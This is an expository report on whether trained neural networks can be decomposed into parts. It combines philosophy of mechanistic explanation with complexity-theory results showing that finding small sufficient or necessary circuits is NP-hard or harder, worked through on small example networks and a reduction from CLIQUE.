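# Computational intractability and the verdict that a neural network cannot be decomposed

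## What it means to say that a network cannot be decomposed

A neural network is a computer program that learns a task from examples instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. To understand how a trained network does its task, researchers usually divide it into parts and work out what each part contributes. Sometimes they find no part with a job of its own, or no set of parts whose jobs add up to the network's behaviour. They may then conclude that the network is an "integrated system", meaning that one cannot explain its behaviour by assigning separate tasks to separate parts. This report calls that conclusion the integration verdict.

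Saying that a network "cannot" be decomposed could mean that it has no separable parts, or only that nobody has found them yet. Theoretical computer science suggests a third possibility, that the parts exist but finding them takes more computation than anyone could ever carry out. A researcher who knew which of these was true would know whether to stop looking for parts, try a better method or ask an easier question.

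### Units, weights and parts

The *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy* describes neural networks as simplified models of the brain, made of many units (the counterparts of neurons) and of weights that measure how strongly one unit connects to another. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives from other units by the weights on those connections, adds up the results and passes on a number computed from the total. Units usually sit in layers. The first layer receives the input, such as the pixels of a photograph, the last gives the answer, and the layers between contain hidden units. Training runs many examples through the network and, after each batch, adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. Nobody picks the final weights by hand, so nobody knows beforehand what a given hidden unit will do.

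Anyone who has the trained network can read every weight and record every unit's activity on any input. They can also switch a unit off (ablation), typically by fixing its output at zero or at its average value, and see how the network's answers change. So when researchers fail to find parts in a network, it is usually because they can't make sense of the measurements, and rarely because measurements are missing.

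*Discovering Complexity* (Bechtel and Richardson, 1993), a philosophical study of how biologists and psychologists explain complicated systems, splits the search for parts into two steps. Decomposition divides the system's activity into component operations, and localization assigns those operations to physical parts. Both are rules of thumb that assume the system can be divided in this way, and that assumption is sometimes false. Bechtel and Richardson add that a part need not occupy one continuous region. A hundred units scattered over ten layers could count as one part if together they do one job. Finding a task spread over many places therefore does not prove that the system lacks parts.

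Ablating a part of a system shows what the rest of the system does without it. Inferring what the part contributed when everything was working also requires some account of how the parts interact. In an example that Bechtel and Richardson borrow from the psychologist Richard Gregory, removing a certain resistor from a radio makes the radio hum, but it would be silly to conclude that the resistor is a hum-suppressor.

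### Simon's rooms

Herbert Simon, an economist and one of the founders of artificial intelligence research, gave the idea of a system with separable parts its standard form. In *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962), he called a system nearly decomposable when its parts interact strongly within subsystems and only weakly between them.

His example is a building whose outer walls insulate perfectly. The walls between its rooms insulate well but not perfectly, and thin partitions divide each room into cubicles. If the cubicles all start at different temperatures, then after a few hours those within any one room have nearly the same temperature, though the rooms still differ. After several days the whole building is at one temperature. Simon writes the system as a table whose entry for each pair of cubicles is the rate at which heat flows between them per degree of temperature difference. His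 illustration has eight cubicles in three rooms. Adjoining cubicles in the same room have an entry of 100, and cubicles on opposite sides of a room wall have an entry of 1 or 2. Listing the cubicles room by room puts the large numbers in square blocks along the diagonal, with zeros and small numbers everywhere else.

In a system with such a table, each room behaves almost independently of the others over short periods. Over long periods, the other rooms affect it only in aggregate, so one thermometer per room, rather than one per cubicle, is enough to follow the whole building.

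Near-decomposability comes in degrees, since the analyst chooses how small the numbers outside the blocks must be. Simon conceded that very few of all conceivable systems would pass a strict test, but he thought such systems were common in nature. He argued this with a story about two watchmakers who make watches of 1,000 parts and are often interrupted by telephone calls. One builds stable subassemblies of about ten pieces, so he loses little work when he is interrupted. The other's unfinished watch falls apart every time he puts it down. If the chance of an interruption is one in a hundred for each part added, Simon estimated, the second man needs about four thousand times as long per watch. Complex things that had time to evolve should therefore tend to consist of stable subassemblies.

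Bechtel and Richardson are not convinced that this settles much. They cite Richard Levins and William Wimsatt, who argue that components go on to specialise and depend on each other once they are joined, so a system that starts out decomposable can become less so. The story gives even less reason to expect parts in a neural network, because training normally adjusts all the weights together and a half-built piece never has to hold together by itself.

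Late in the paper, Simon writes that if important systems are complex without being hierarchic, meaning without subsystems inside subsystems, "they may to a considerable extent escape our observation and our understanding." Analysing one would require following the interactions of its elementary parts in detail "beyond our capacities of memory or computation".

Bechtel and Richardson use an example from the geneticist Richard Lewontin to show how many more numbers are needed to describe a population when its genes are linked. With six genes of two variants each, six numbers are enough if the genes pass to offspring independently. If the genes are linked, so that the variants of one tend to be inherited with those of another, the geneticist has to track whole combinations, which takes 63 numbers. Each further gene adds one number in the first case and roughly doubles the count in the second.

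The condition in Simon's remark, that a system has no hierarchy, is about the system and would hold whoever studied it, while the consequence is about investigators with limited memories and computers. Simon explicitly leaves open whether we understand the world because it is hierarchic or it looks hierarchic because everything else eludes us. Early in the paper, he also says that someone can believe in principle that the parts explain the whole and still be a holist in practice.

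But in the case he describes, the computation becomes unmanageable *because* the structure is missing. The structure can also be present but unlabeled. If the rows and columns of Simon's table were shuffled and the room names erased, the rooms would still exist, but nobody could see the blocks. Recovering the rooms would be easy in this case. Once we delete every entry of 2 or less, each group of cubicles still linked, directly or through intermediaries, is a room. A computer could do this for a very large building. Other hidden structures may be harder to recover. Simon observes that we can exploit the redundancy in a complex structure only once we have found the right representation of it, and finding that representation may itself take computation.

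### How far a system can be from having parts

Bechtel and Richardson describe the path research typically follows as the simple picture of parts breaks down. Bechtel (1997) illustrates the stages in *Dynamics and Decomposition* with examples from the study of the brain.

Scientists often begin with simple localization, which assigns a whole activity to one component. In 1861 Paul Broca attributed articulate speech to a single area of the frontal cortex. New evidence usually undermines such an account, and scientists replace it with complex localization, in which several components each do part of the work and pass their results along in a line. Bechtel's example is Carl Wernicke's 1874 research, which distinguished various language tasks and placed them in different areas. Then researchers find connections running backwards as well as forwards, and model the system as integrated. Bechtel's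 example here is the visual system of the macaque monkey, in which Felleman and van Essen (1991) identified 32 regions and roughly 300 sets of connections, about a third of those possible, most of them running in both directions.

Bechtel's term "integrated system" does not mean the same as the integration verdict. He insists that the components of an integrated system still carry out specific tasks. In the macaque, for example, different regions process colour, shape and movement, but they are not isolated, because each region's activity modulates that of others. Bechtel and Richardson go further in their 1993 book, writing that the organisation of an integrated system helps to determine what each constituent does, which makes the system only "minimally decomposable", and that in some organisms the constituents have no independent function that one could isolate. A researcher who calls a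 neural network integrated may thus mean that its parts interact a great deal, or may mean the integration verdict, that it has no parts with tasks.

Psychologists and philosophers of the period called neural networks connectionist networks. Bechtel and Richardson describe an approach that explains a system by the interactions of simple components, without assigning functions to individual components. They connect this approach with advances in mathematical modelling, and a late chapter of their *Discovering Complexity* discusses "emergent" phenomena in interconnected networks. The approach comes close to the integration verdict, or at least to a style of explanation that someone might adopt after reaching it.

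By 1997 Bechtel was stressing that networks can have working parts. He cites an experiment by Jacobs, Jordan and Barto (1991), who joined three small networks to a fourth that selected which of them responded to each input. The task was to report either which letter appeared or where. During training the system came to use a network without hidden units for location and one with hidden units for identity, though the experimenters had not assigned these roles. This is decent evidence that learning can distribute tasks over parts, but weaker evidence about ordinary networks, since the experimenters supplied the separate parts and left only the allocation to learning.

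Bechtel also discusses networks that reproduce the double dissociation, a pattern seen after brain injury in which one kind of damage harms ability A and spares B, while another does the reverse. Neurologists had taken such patterns as signs of separate pathways. Plaut and colleagues (1996) obtained them from a single network, and Bechtel accepts that the pattern alone does not prove complete separation. He thinks the damaged networks behave this way because different portions of them do different work, so his explanation still divides the network into parts, though less strictly than the neurologists did.

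Others think that a looser notion of parts will not save the programme. Silberstein and Chemero (2013) argue in *Constraints on localization and decomposition as explanatory strategies in the biological sciences* that systems neuroscience, which studies how large populations of neurons work together, already contains explanations that violate both localization and decomposition. They conclude that philosophers must either broaden the idea of mechanistic explanation to include these cases or admit that biology has counterexamples to it.

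This claim is about explanations, and a system can have parts even if a good explanation of it mentions none. The gas laws, for example, don't mention molecules, but gases are made of them. A follow-up chapter, *Constraints on Localization and Decomposition as Explanatory Strategies in the Biological Sciences 2.0*, tries to address this by arguing that the violations come from features of most complex biological systems, involving context dependence and constraints that act on the whole system, rather than from the network models neuroscientists use. *Emergence in the brain, Part II*, a post on a philosophy blog, describes a possible case in which two or more brain regions jointly carry out a basic function but none has a well-defined function alone.

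A defender of decomposition can redraw the boundary and count the two regions as one part. This is reasonable for two regions out of thirty-two, but it becomes uninformative if the part has to grow until it includes most of the brain. One can also call each unit of a neural network a part whose task is to compute its own weighted sum, but this explains very little. Every network can be decomposed in both of these trivial ways, so the integration verdict is informative only if one has first specified how large a part may be and what it must do to count as having a task.

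### Three readings of the verdict

Suppose researchers have agreed on such a standard, with a limit on size and a test of whether the proposed parts account for the behaviour. They then search a particular trained network and find no decomposition that meets the standard.

On the ontological reading, the verdict is a claim about the network alone. It is true if no decomposition of the network meets the standard, and false if one does, even if nobody ever finds it. Finding one, even by a lucky guess, is enough to refute the verdict. Establishing the verdict is much harder, because one has to rule out every candidate, either one by one or by a general argument.

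On the method-limit reading, the verdict describes the results of the search so far. It is true if the methods tried have found no decomposition that meets the standard and, for all anyone knows, a better method might find one. The verdict is therefore relative to a date and a set of tools, and a new method could overturn it. It leaves open whether the parts exist, so someone can accept it whether or not they expect the parts to be found.

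The candidate for a third status is the intractability reading, on which a decomposition that meets the standard exists but no feasible procedure can find it. This contradicts the ontological reading, since it says that a decomposition exists. It is also much stronger than the method-limit reading, because it covers procedures that nobody has thought of yet. Supporting it requires grounds for believing in a decomposition that one cannot produce, and a separate reason to think that no feasible method will ever produce it. An unsuccessful search provides neither, because it would look the same under all three readings.

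### What "no feasible procedure" means

The second half of the intractability reading gets its meaning from complexity theory, the branch of computer science that studies how much computation different problems require. A problem here is a general question that can be asked about any of infinitely many inputs, and each input is an instance. Theorists count the steps a procedure takes and study how the count grows with the size of the input, written *n*. A procedure runs in polynomial time if the count never exceeds a constant times some fixed power of *n*, such as *n*² or *n*³. Theorists call such procedures feasible. When *n* = 100, a procedure that needs *n*³ steps takes a million, which a computer completes in an instant, while one that needs 2ⁿ steps takes more than 10³⁰. The class P consists of the yes-or-no problems that some polynomial-time procedure solves.

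A festival organiser has 100 volunteers, each with a few skills, and wants to know whether a team of at most 20 can cover a long list of required skills, such as first aid, sign language and driving a van. She can check a proposed team in a few minutes, but finding one by testing every combination could take far longer. There are about 5 × 10²⁰ possible teams of 20, and a computer that tested a billion per second would need some 17,000 years to test them all. Better methods skip most of the teams and often work very well, but nobody has found one that is both fast and right for every possible roster of volunteers and skills.

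The friend's list of names is a certificate, a short piece of evidence that makes a claim feasible to check. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems in which every "yes" has a certificate. It contains all of P, because anyone who can solve a problem quickly can also check an answer quickly. A problem is NP-hard if it is at least as hard as everything in NP, meaning that instances of any NP problem can be feasibly translated into instances of it with the same answers. The festival problem, known as set cover, is NP-hard, so a fast and always correct method for choosing volunteers would yield fast methods for thousands of other problems in timetabling, routing and circuit design. Asking whether such a method exists is the same as asking whether P = NP. That question has been open since the early 1970s, and most specialists expect the answer to be no.

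NP-hardness implies less than people often think. A large number of candidates does not make a problem hard. A road map offers an astronomical number of routes between two cities, yet finding the shortest is feasible, as was recovering Simon's rooms. Hardness is also a property of the problem as a whole, so a particular instance may be easy. If one volunteer has every skill, the organiser can choose that person immediately. Shortcuts can also work well enough when brute force is hopeless. Bechtel and Richardson put the number of possible lines of play in a 60-move game of chess, with 30 choices at each move, at roughly 10⁸⁸, yet people still play good chess.

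Researchers call a small set of a neural network's units a circuit if it does the work of the whole network. Before anyone can prove that finding a circuit is hard, they have to define what counts as doing that work, and on which inputs the circuit must do it.

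## What counts as a circuit, and as a small one

Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, express the search for the parts of a network responsible for its behavior as a list of exact problems, which they call queries. They work with the multi-layer perceptron, a layered network in which every unit feeds every unit in the next layer. A circuit is a subset of the network's units together with the connections among them, and its size is the number of units in it. M(x) is the network's output on an input x, and C(x) is the output on x after deleting every unit outside the circuit C.

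In the most basic query, a researcher supplies a network M, an input x and a whole number u. The correct answer is a circuit C in M with at most u units for which C(x) = M(x), or "none" if M has no such circuit. A circuit that passes this test is called a sufficient circuit. The other queries change what the circuit must do, which inputs it must work on, or how small it must be.

### Four queries on a six-unit network

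Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, describe a network small enough to check every circuit in it by hand. It takes two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each of which is 0 or 1. Unit v₁ copies x₂, while v₂ and v₃ both copy x₁. Units v₄ and v₅ both compute x₁ ⊕ x₂. The symbol ⊕ means "exclusive or" (XOR), which gives 1 if an odd number of its inputs are 1 and 0 otherwise. The last unit, v₆, computes x₂ ⊕ x₂, which is always 0. The network's answer is the XOR of all six units. Since v₂ cancels v₃ and v₄ cancels v₅, the answer always equals x₂.

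Here v₁ is a sufficient circuit by itself. v₂ and v₄ together also form one, because x₁ ⊕ (x₁ ⊕ x₂) = x₂. Of the 64 subsets of the six units, 16 give the right answer on all four inputs. A researcher who finds a sufficient circuit learns which units are enough to produce a behaviour, and can then work out the network's answer without running the other units.

In the ablation query, the researcher looks for a set of at most u units whose removal changes the network's answer. Removing v₂ changes the answer to x₁ ⊕ x₂, because nothing then cancels v₃, and this is wrong whenever x₁ is 1. But a network can compute x₂ without v₂, so the warning from Gregory's radio applies here too. An ablated set shows which units the network depends on as currently configured, which is enough for someone who only wants to disable a behaviour but is a poor guide to what the units contribute.

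Adolfi and colleagues formally define a necessary circuit as a set of units that shares at least one member with every sufficient circuit. In the six-unit network, v₁ alone does not qualify, because v₂ and v₄ are sufficient without it. The set {v₁, v₂, v₃} overlaps with all 16 sufficient circuits, and no smaller set does. Removing a necessary circuit disables the behaviour, however many backups the network has. An overview table in the same paper describes necessary circuits differently, as the neurons that belong to all circuits for a behaviour. By that description, the six-unit network's necessary circuit would be empty, because no unit belongs to all 16.

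Critics of ablation object that zero is an arbitrary value that the unit may never take normally. Patching avoids this by using values from a real run. The researcher picks an input y whose output they want, records the values of the units in C on y, and pastes them into runs on other inputs, leaving the units outside C at their usual values for those inputs. If the network outputs M(y) every time, C is a patched circuit. In the example, pasting v₁'s value from an input with x₂ = 1 makes the network output 1 on every input. Patched circuits are therefore useful for steering a network or editing what it does.

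### Some inputs or all of them

Each query has a local version, which covers a finite set of known inputs, and a global version, which covers every possible input. A sufficient circuit is locally faithful if it agrees with the network on the known inputs, and globally faithful if it agrees on every possible input.

A circuit can be locally faithful by luck. Unit v₄ computes x₁ ⊕ x₂, which equals x₂ whenever x₁ is 0, so a researcher who happened to test only those inputs would find that v₄ alone always matched the network's output, even though it fails when x₁ is 1.

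Hadad and colleagues found something similar in trained networks. They took four small networks that process images and removed components one at a time, as long as the output on sampled images stayed within a set tolerance. Then they checked whether each resulting circuit stayed within the tolerance for every slight change to those images' pixel values. In a 31-unit network that reads handwritten digits, about 19% of the circuits passed. The best figure for any of the four networks was 46.5%, and the worst was under 10%. The researchers found circuits that did pass by removing a component only after proving that the output would stay within the tolerance for all of these changes. In the digit network, these circuits had about 16 units instead of about 13, and the search took around ten minutes instead of a third of a second. Even these circuits are faithful only near the sampled images,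 which is much weaker than being faithful on every possible input.

Global faithfulness is the safer guarantee, but it requires a circuit to reproduce everything the network does. If the network does many things, such a circuit is a smaller copy of the network rather than a part with one task. Someone looking for the part of a language model that does addition would want a circuit that is faithful on addition problems, regardless of how it handles other inputs. So local faithfulness is closer to what decomposition requires, provided that the chosen inputs cover the task well enough to catch cases like v₄.

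### The whole network always passes

Every network is a sufficient circuit for itself on any inputs. It also overlaps with all its sufficient circuits, and patching all of it with activity from y produces M(y). Since every network contains a sufficient circuit, containing one is no evidence that a network has parts.

With a size limit, the statement can be false. Suppose a network checks a form with ten questions. Ten units check each question and send a signal if they find an error, and a single output unit rejects the form if it receives any signal. If every unit is needed for at least one form, the smallest globally faithful circuit is the entire network of 101 units, so no such circuit has 50 units or fewer. A locally faithful circuit can be smaller. On a form with an error in question 3, that question's ten units and the output unit are enough.

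Another way to exclude the trivial answer is to require a minimal circuit, roughly one with no unnecessary parts. This makes the search harder, but every network has a minimal circuit, even in the strictest sense. A network has finitely many subsets of units, and at least one of them, the whole network, is sufficient, so some sufficient circuit must be the smallest. In the form checker, that circuit is the whole network.

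The choice of standard affects how much the intractability reading claims, because that reading includes the claim that a decomposition exists. If a decomposition only has to be minimal, every network has one, including thoroughly integrated networks. If it also has to fall within a size limit, the claim that one exists is informative, but it requires grounds for thinking that the particular network meets the limit.

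### Four grades of minimality

Whether a circuit counts as having nothing superfluous depends on which removals one considers. Hadad and colleagues distinguish four grades of minimality, all of which require the circuit to be faithful by the researcher's chosen test.

A circuit is quasi-minimal, a notion from Adolfi and colleagues, if it has at least one unit whose removal breaks it. It is locally minimal if removing any single unit breaks it. It is subset-minimal if removing any selection of its units, whether one or several, breaks it. It is cardinally minimal if no faithful circuit anywhere in the network has fewer units. Each grade implies the weaker ones, except in networks so simple that the empty circuit is faithful.

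In the six-unit network, with agreement on all four inputs as the test, a different circuit stops at each grade:

| Circuit | What it computes | Highest grade it meets | Why it fails the next grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| {v₁, v₆} | x₂ ⊕ 0 = x₂ | Quasi-minimal | Removing v₆ makes no difference |
| {v₁, v₂, v₃} | x₂ ⊕ x₁ ⊕ x₁ = x₂ | Locally minimal | Removing v₂ and v₃ together leaves v₁, which is faithful |
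| {v₂, v₄} | x₁ ⊕ (x₁ ⊕ x₂) = x₂ | Subset-minimal | {v₁} is faithful and smaller |
| {v₁} | x₂ | Cardinally minimal | There is no higher grade |

Quasi-minimality is a very weak condition. The whole six-unit network satisfies it because removing v₁ breaks the network, even though v₆ is not needed. Hadad and colleagues illustrate quasi-minimality with {v₁, v₂, v₃, v₄, v₅}, on the grounds that one can drop v₂ and v₃ together, or v₄ and v₅ together. But dropping any one of the five units breaks that circuit, so it is also locally minimal, and {v₁, v₆} is a clearer example.

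The second row of the table shows how the ordinary laboratory practice of removing units one at a time can mislead. A researcher who did this with {v₁, v₂, v₃} would conclude that all three units matter, when v₂ and v₃ only cancel each other. To discover this, the researcher has to try removing pairs. In a larger circuit, the researcher may also have to try triples or bigger groups, and the number of groups grows exponentially with the size of the circuit.

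The problem disappears if the test of faithfulness is monotonic, meaning that adding units to a faithful circuit never breaks it. Suppose that every single removal breaks a circuit C, but some smaller subset of its units is faithful. If we add the missing units back until only one is absent, monotonicity implies that the result is still faithful. This contradicts the assumption that removing any one unit breaks C. So under a monotonic test, a locally minimal circuit is always subset-minimal. Monotonicity fails in the six-unit network, where {v₁} is faithful but {v₁, v₂} isn't. Hadad and colleagues prove that some stricter tests are monotonic, under a technical condition on the activations. These tests require the circuit to keep agreeing with the network while the units outside it vary over a wide range of values, instead of staying at zero.

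Adolfi and colleagues use "minimal" for what Hadad and colleagues call subset-minimal, and "minimum" for cardinally minimal. Both papers prefer small circuits because a short description is easier to understand. That is plausible when choosing between {v₁} and {v₁, v₂, v₃}, but the number of units in a circuit does not measure how hard it is to explain what they do.

### Whether finding a circuit is decomposing

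Mechanistic interpretability tries to explain trained networks by their internal workings, and its name invites comparison with what philosophers mean by a mechanism. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) adopts Bechtel and Abrahamsen's definition, on which a mechanism performs its function in virtue of its component parts, their operations and their organisation. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) gives much the same account, but explicitly requires causal interactions between the parts.

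A sufficient circuit meets some of these requirements. It consists of real units with real connections, and running it alone is a causal test that it could have failed. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) requires explanations to refer to real entities in the model and to be falsifiable, and a sufficient circuit does well by that standard. Its wiring is also a kind of organisation. But the definition doesn't group the circuit's units into parts or assign operations to any of them.

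In Bechtel and Richardson's terms, finding a sufficient circuit is localization without decomposition. It assigns a whole behaviour to one set of units, as Broca assigned speech to one region of the brain, without explaining how those units produce it. Adolfi and colleagues define only one query about what individual units respond to, a search for "gnostic" neurons. These are active above some threshold on every input in one set (such as pictures with dogs) and below it on every input in another (pictures without dogs). Knowing that a unit detects dogs begins to describe its function, but doesn't explain what the rest of the network does with that information.

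A network can have a good decomposition and no small circuit. The form checker divides into ten groups with a task each, but its only globally faithful circuit is the whole network. A small circuit can also lack a good decomposition. Suppose a network of a million units has a sufficient circuit of 200 units, so entangled that no group of them has a describable task. The search for a circuit has succeeded, but the integration verdict is still correct about those 200 units.

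It is also unclear whether units are the right things to select. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) describes how to divide a network into interpretable constituents as a core open problem, because neurons and other obvious structural components often fail to match functional roles. Part of the difficulty, as Davies and Khakzar (2024) explain in *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability*, is that networks typically spread one feature over many neurons, and a single neuron may help represent several unrelated things. Bechtel and Richardson already allowed a part to consist of scattered pieces, but here the pieces also belong to other parts. A circuit query can only select a subset of neurons, so it may never isolate the part.

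Davies and Khakzar distinguish two goals that identifying a set of units does not achieve by itself. Semantic interpretation establishes what a network represents, and algorithmic interpretation establishes what operations it performs on those representations. They class circuit discovery as algorithmic, but remark that without some interpretation, the only "algorithm" one can point to in a trained network is the network's own step-by-step calculation. Similarly, a sufficient circuit that nobody has interpreted is only a shorter calculation, which a person may or may not be able to follow.

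One reply from defenders of circuit analysis is to broaden what a circuit can contain. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) allows the nodes of a circuit to be features as well as structural components, and concludes that a circuit can "serve as a description of the underlying mechanism". This is convincing when researchers already know what the features stand for, since a diagram of meaningful items and their interactions is most of what a mechanist wants. But the meaning then comes from the work that identified the features, not from the search for a sufficient circuit.

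Another reply is that circuits are a first step. Adolfi and colleagues describe circuit discovery as a bottom-up method that isolates the relevant units and then builds more abstract descriptions on top of them. This works in the six-unit network. Once a researcher has the circuit {v₂, v₄}, it is easy to see that v₄ mixes the two inputs and v₂ supplies what is needed to remove x₁ again. That is a good decomposition, though a search that returned {v₁} would have led to a different one. The definitions don't determine whether the second step will be this easy in large networks. According to *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026), many researchers take it as a working assumption that circuits implement algorithms people can to some extent understand.

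Adolfi and colleagues are mostly pragmatic. They regard the nature of mechanistic understanding as contentious, and think it enough for their purposes if a circuit is short and helps someone explain, predict or control the network. This seems right for control, because an engineer can use a necessary circuit to remove a dangerous behaviour without knowing what any unit in it does. They also propose future work on queries that would bridge the gap between circuits and algorithms that people can understand, so they evidently agree that there is a gap.

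The gap limits what proofs about circuits can show about decomposition. Suppose the agreed standard for a decomposition requires that the parts responsible for a behaviour total at most k units and reproduce it when run alone. Any such decomposition, without its job descriptions, is a sufficient circuit of at most k units. Yet decomposing a network need not be as hard as finding a small circuit in it, because a decomposition procedure may correctly report failure on the million-unit network above, whose small circuit has no parts with tasks. The procedure has to succeed only on networks whose circuits are suitably organised, and those might be the easy ones, as Simon's rooms were easy to recover. A proof that small circuits are hard to find carries over to decomposition if the circuits hidden in the networks used in the proof are made of units with describable jobs.

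## What has been proved about finding circuits

Theorists usually prove that a problem is NP-hard by reduction, a feasible procedure for translating every instance of a problem known to be hard into an instance of the new one. Adolfi and colleagues use reductions for circuit queries, and their simplest proof is short enough to follow in full.

### From cliques to circuits

The proof starts from CLIQUE, a standard NP-hard problem about graphs. A graph is a set of points, called vertices, with lines, called edges, joining some of the pairs. A clique is a set of vertices in which every pair is joined by an edge. Given a graph and a number k, the problem is to decide whether the graph contains a clique of k vertices.

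Take a graph with vertices A, B, C, D and E and edges AB, AC, BC, CD and DE, and let k be 3. The only clique of three is ABC. The recipe turns this graph into a network of 12 units in four layers:

- One input unit passes on the input, which is 1.
- Five vertex units, one per vertex, each copy the input unit.
- Five edge units, one per edge, each add up the signals from the two vertices at their ends and subtract 1.
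- One output unit adds up the signals from the edge units and subtracts 2.

Each subtracted number is a negative bias, a constant that a unit adds to its total whatever its input. The input and hidden units pass on their total if it is positive and 0 otherwise. The output unit outputs 1 if its total is positive and 0 otherwise. For other values of k, the output unit subtracts k(k − 1)/2 − 1, which is one less than the number of edges in a clique of k vertices.

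When the whole network runs, every vertex unit passes on 1. Every edge unit then computes 1 + 1 − 1 = 1, and the output unit computes 5 − 2 = 3, so the answer is 1.

We can now ask whether this network has a sufficient circuit of at most eight units. The input and output units have to stay, which leaves room for six of the ten hidden units, and there are 210 ways to choose six. An edge unit that has lost one of its vertices computes 1 − 1 = 0, so the circuit needs three edge units with both of their vertices present to keep the output positive. That leaves room for only three vertex units, and three edges fit among three vertices only if they form a triangle. So exactly one of the 210 choices works, which is A, B, C and the edges between them. The path AB, BC, CD would also supply three active edges, but it needs four vertices, which makes nine units in all.

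The same counting works for every graph. If a graph has a clique of k vertices, keeping its vertex units and edge units gives a sufficient circuit of k + k(k − 1)/2 + 2 units. Conversely, any sufficient circuit of that size needs at least k(k − 1)/2 active edge units. Fewer than k vertices can't have that many edges among them, so the circuit's remaining units must include exactly k vertex units, and those vertices form a clique.

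The proof requires the graph to have at least k(k − 1)/2 edges, because otherwise the full network already outputs 0. Graphs with fewer edges can be set aside, since they cannot contain such a clique. The output unit must also return 0 when its total is exactly 0. Adolfi and colleagues elsewhere define it to return 1 in that case, but then two active edges would be enough, and the proof would need a bias of −3.

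The triangle in this example is easy to find, but a graph of 1,000 vertices has more than 10⁴¹ sets of 20 vertices to consider. A clique of 20 corresponds to a circuit of 212 units. A feasible procedure that always found such circuits would also provide a feasible way to solve CLIQUE, and therefore every problem in NP.

The hidden circuits here consist of units with describable jobs, as the step from circuits to decomposition requires. A vertex unit signals that its vertex is present, an edge unit checks that both its ends are present, and the output unit tests whether there are enough edges. Every other unit in the network also has a describable job, so someone who knows the graph can explain the whole network unit by unit, yet still have no feasible way to find the smallest sufficient circuit. The proof therefore shows that decomposition is hard under a standard that includes a size limit,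 but it gives no reason to think that these networks are hard to understand.

### Faithfulness on every input

The query in the example is local because it concerns one known input. It is NP-complete, meaning it is both NP-hard and in NP. It is in NP because a single run is enough to check a proposed circuit. Adolfi and colleagues see a practical advantage in this, because researchers can feasibly rewrite any problem in NP as a question about whether some assignment of true and false values makes a logical formula true. Programmers have spent decades improving software for such questions, and it often works well on large cases.

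The 12-unit network shows that the global query is also NP-hard. The network has only two possible inputs, and on an input of 0 no hidden unit is active, so the circuit and the network both output 0.

Adolfi and colleagues also prove the stronger result that the global query is complete for a class called Σ₂ᵖ ("sigma-two-p"), which again means that the query belongs to the class and is at least as hard as everything in it. The class contains questions of the form "is there an X such that, for every Y, some feasible test comes out true?" In the global query, X is the circuit, Y is an input and the test compares the circuit's output with the network's. Questions in NP lack the "for every Y" part. Testing a proposed circuit on every input is infeasible for a network with 300 yes-or-no inputs, which can be combined in about 2 × 10⁹⁰ ways. Most specialists believe that Σ₂ᵖ contains problems outside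 NP.

The stronger proof starts from a problem about statements that are true whatever happens. One example is "It is raining, or it is not raining, or it is Tuesday", which would still always be true without the part about Tuesday. The general problem is to take a long statement of this kind, in which each alternative combines three simple claims, and decide whether some k of the alternatives are enough to cover every case.

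The proof translates it into a network with one unit for each simple claim, one for the claim's negation and two for each alternative. Another unit stops the circuit from dropping any simple claim. The network outputs 1 when at least one alternative is true, and since the alternatives together cover every case, it always outputs 1. A circuit that keeps k alternatives is globally faithful exactly when those k still cover every case.

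According to Adolfi and colleagues, the gap between the local and global queries partly explains "interpretability illusions", in which a circuit matches the network on the researchers' tests but fails on other inputs. That may be right for large networks, where nobody can test every input. But a badly chosen test set is enough to cause the problem, as happened with unit v₄ in a network with only four possible inputs.

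### How many circuits there are

A search that cannot examine every candidate might still succeed if good circuits are common, so Adolfi and colleagues also study the problem of counting them. The class #P (pronounced "sharp P") contains problems that ask how many solutions exist, where each proposed solution is feasible to check. Counting solutions is at least as hard as deciding whether any exist, and probably much harder. A feasible procedure for the hardest problems in #P would make every problem in NP, Σ₂ᵖ and the higher classes of the polynomial hierarchy feasible to solve.

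The recipe for CLIQUE settles this case too, because it preserves the number of solutions. Each clique of k vertices corresponds to exactly one circuit of the permitted size, so counting the circuits would count the cliques. The local counting problem is #P-complete. The global one is #P-hard, which means at least as hard as everything in #P but perhaps not in the class itself. (The main text of the paper calls it complete at one point, but the theorem proves only hardness.)

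For these problems, even a rough count of the circuits is NP-hard to compute, although some other #P-complete problems are easier to approximate than to solve exactly. An estimate that is correct to within a factor has to distinguish zero circuits from one, and that answers the NP-hard question of whether any circuit exists.

Adolfi and colleagues note that if circuits were plentiful, heuristics (shortcuts that often work but carry no guarantee) might find them more easily. But each circuit would then be a competing explanation of the same behaviour.

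### Shallow networks and small circuits

A proof that a problem is NP-hard for networks in general leaves open the possibility that only some feature of them, such as great depth, makes it hard. Researchers investigate this using parameterized complexity theory. They choose some features of an instance as parameters and ask whether the explosive growth in running time can be confined to them.

Suppose the parameter is k, the size of the clique or circuit being sought. A procedure that took 2ᵏ × n² steps would be useful whenever k was small. With n = 1,000 and k = 10, it would need about a billion steps. Trying every set of k units takes roughly nᵏ steps, which is 10³⁰ for the same numbers. A problem is fixed-parameter tractable (FPT) if some procedure solves it in a time equal to some function of the parameters multiplied by a fixed power of n, as in the first example. W[1]-hard problems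 have no such procedure unless FPT = W[1], which most specialists reject, much as they reject P = NP.

CLIQUE is W[1]-hard when k is the parameter. The network built from a CLIQUE instance always has four layers, one input unit, one output unit and no weight above 1, and its biases and the size of the requested circuit depend only on k. The search for a sufficient circuit therefore stays W[1]-hard even when all these quantities are parameters together, so restricting it to shallow networks or small circuits doesn't make it feasible.

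The number of units per layer remains large in these networks. If the total number of units is the parameter, the problem becomes fixed-parameter tractable, but only because an algorithm can then try all 2ⁿ subsets of the n units. The same is true if depth and width are both parameters, since together they limit the total. Trying every subset is impractical for a network of a million units.

Some other queries are hard even for shallower networks. For example, finding a small set of units whose clamping changes the network's answer is hard even with a single hidden layer. Clamping a unit means holding its output at a fixed value, whatever input it receives.

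### The other queries

In the hardness proof for ablation, each vertex has a unit whose actual function is to suppress it, unlike the resistor in Gregory's radio. Ablating k of these units releases k vertices, which switches the output on exactly when those vertices form a clique.

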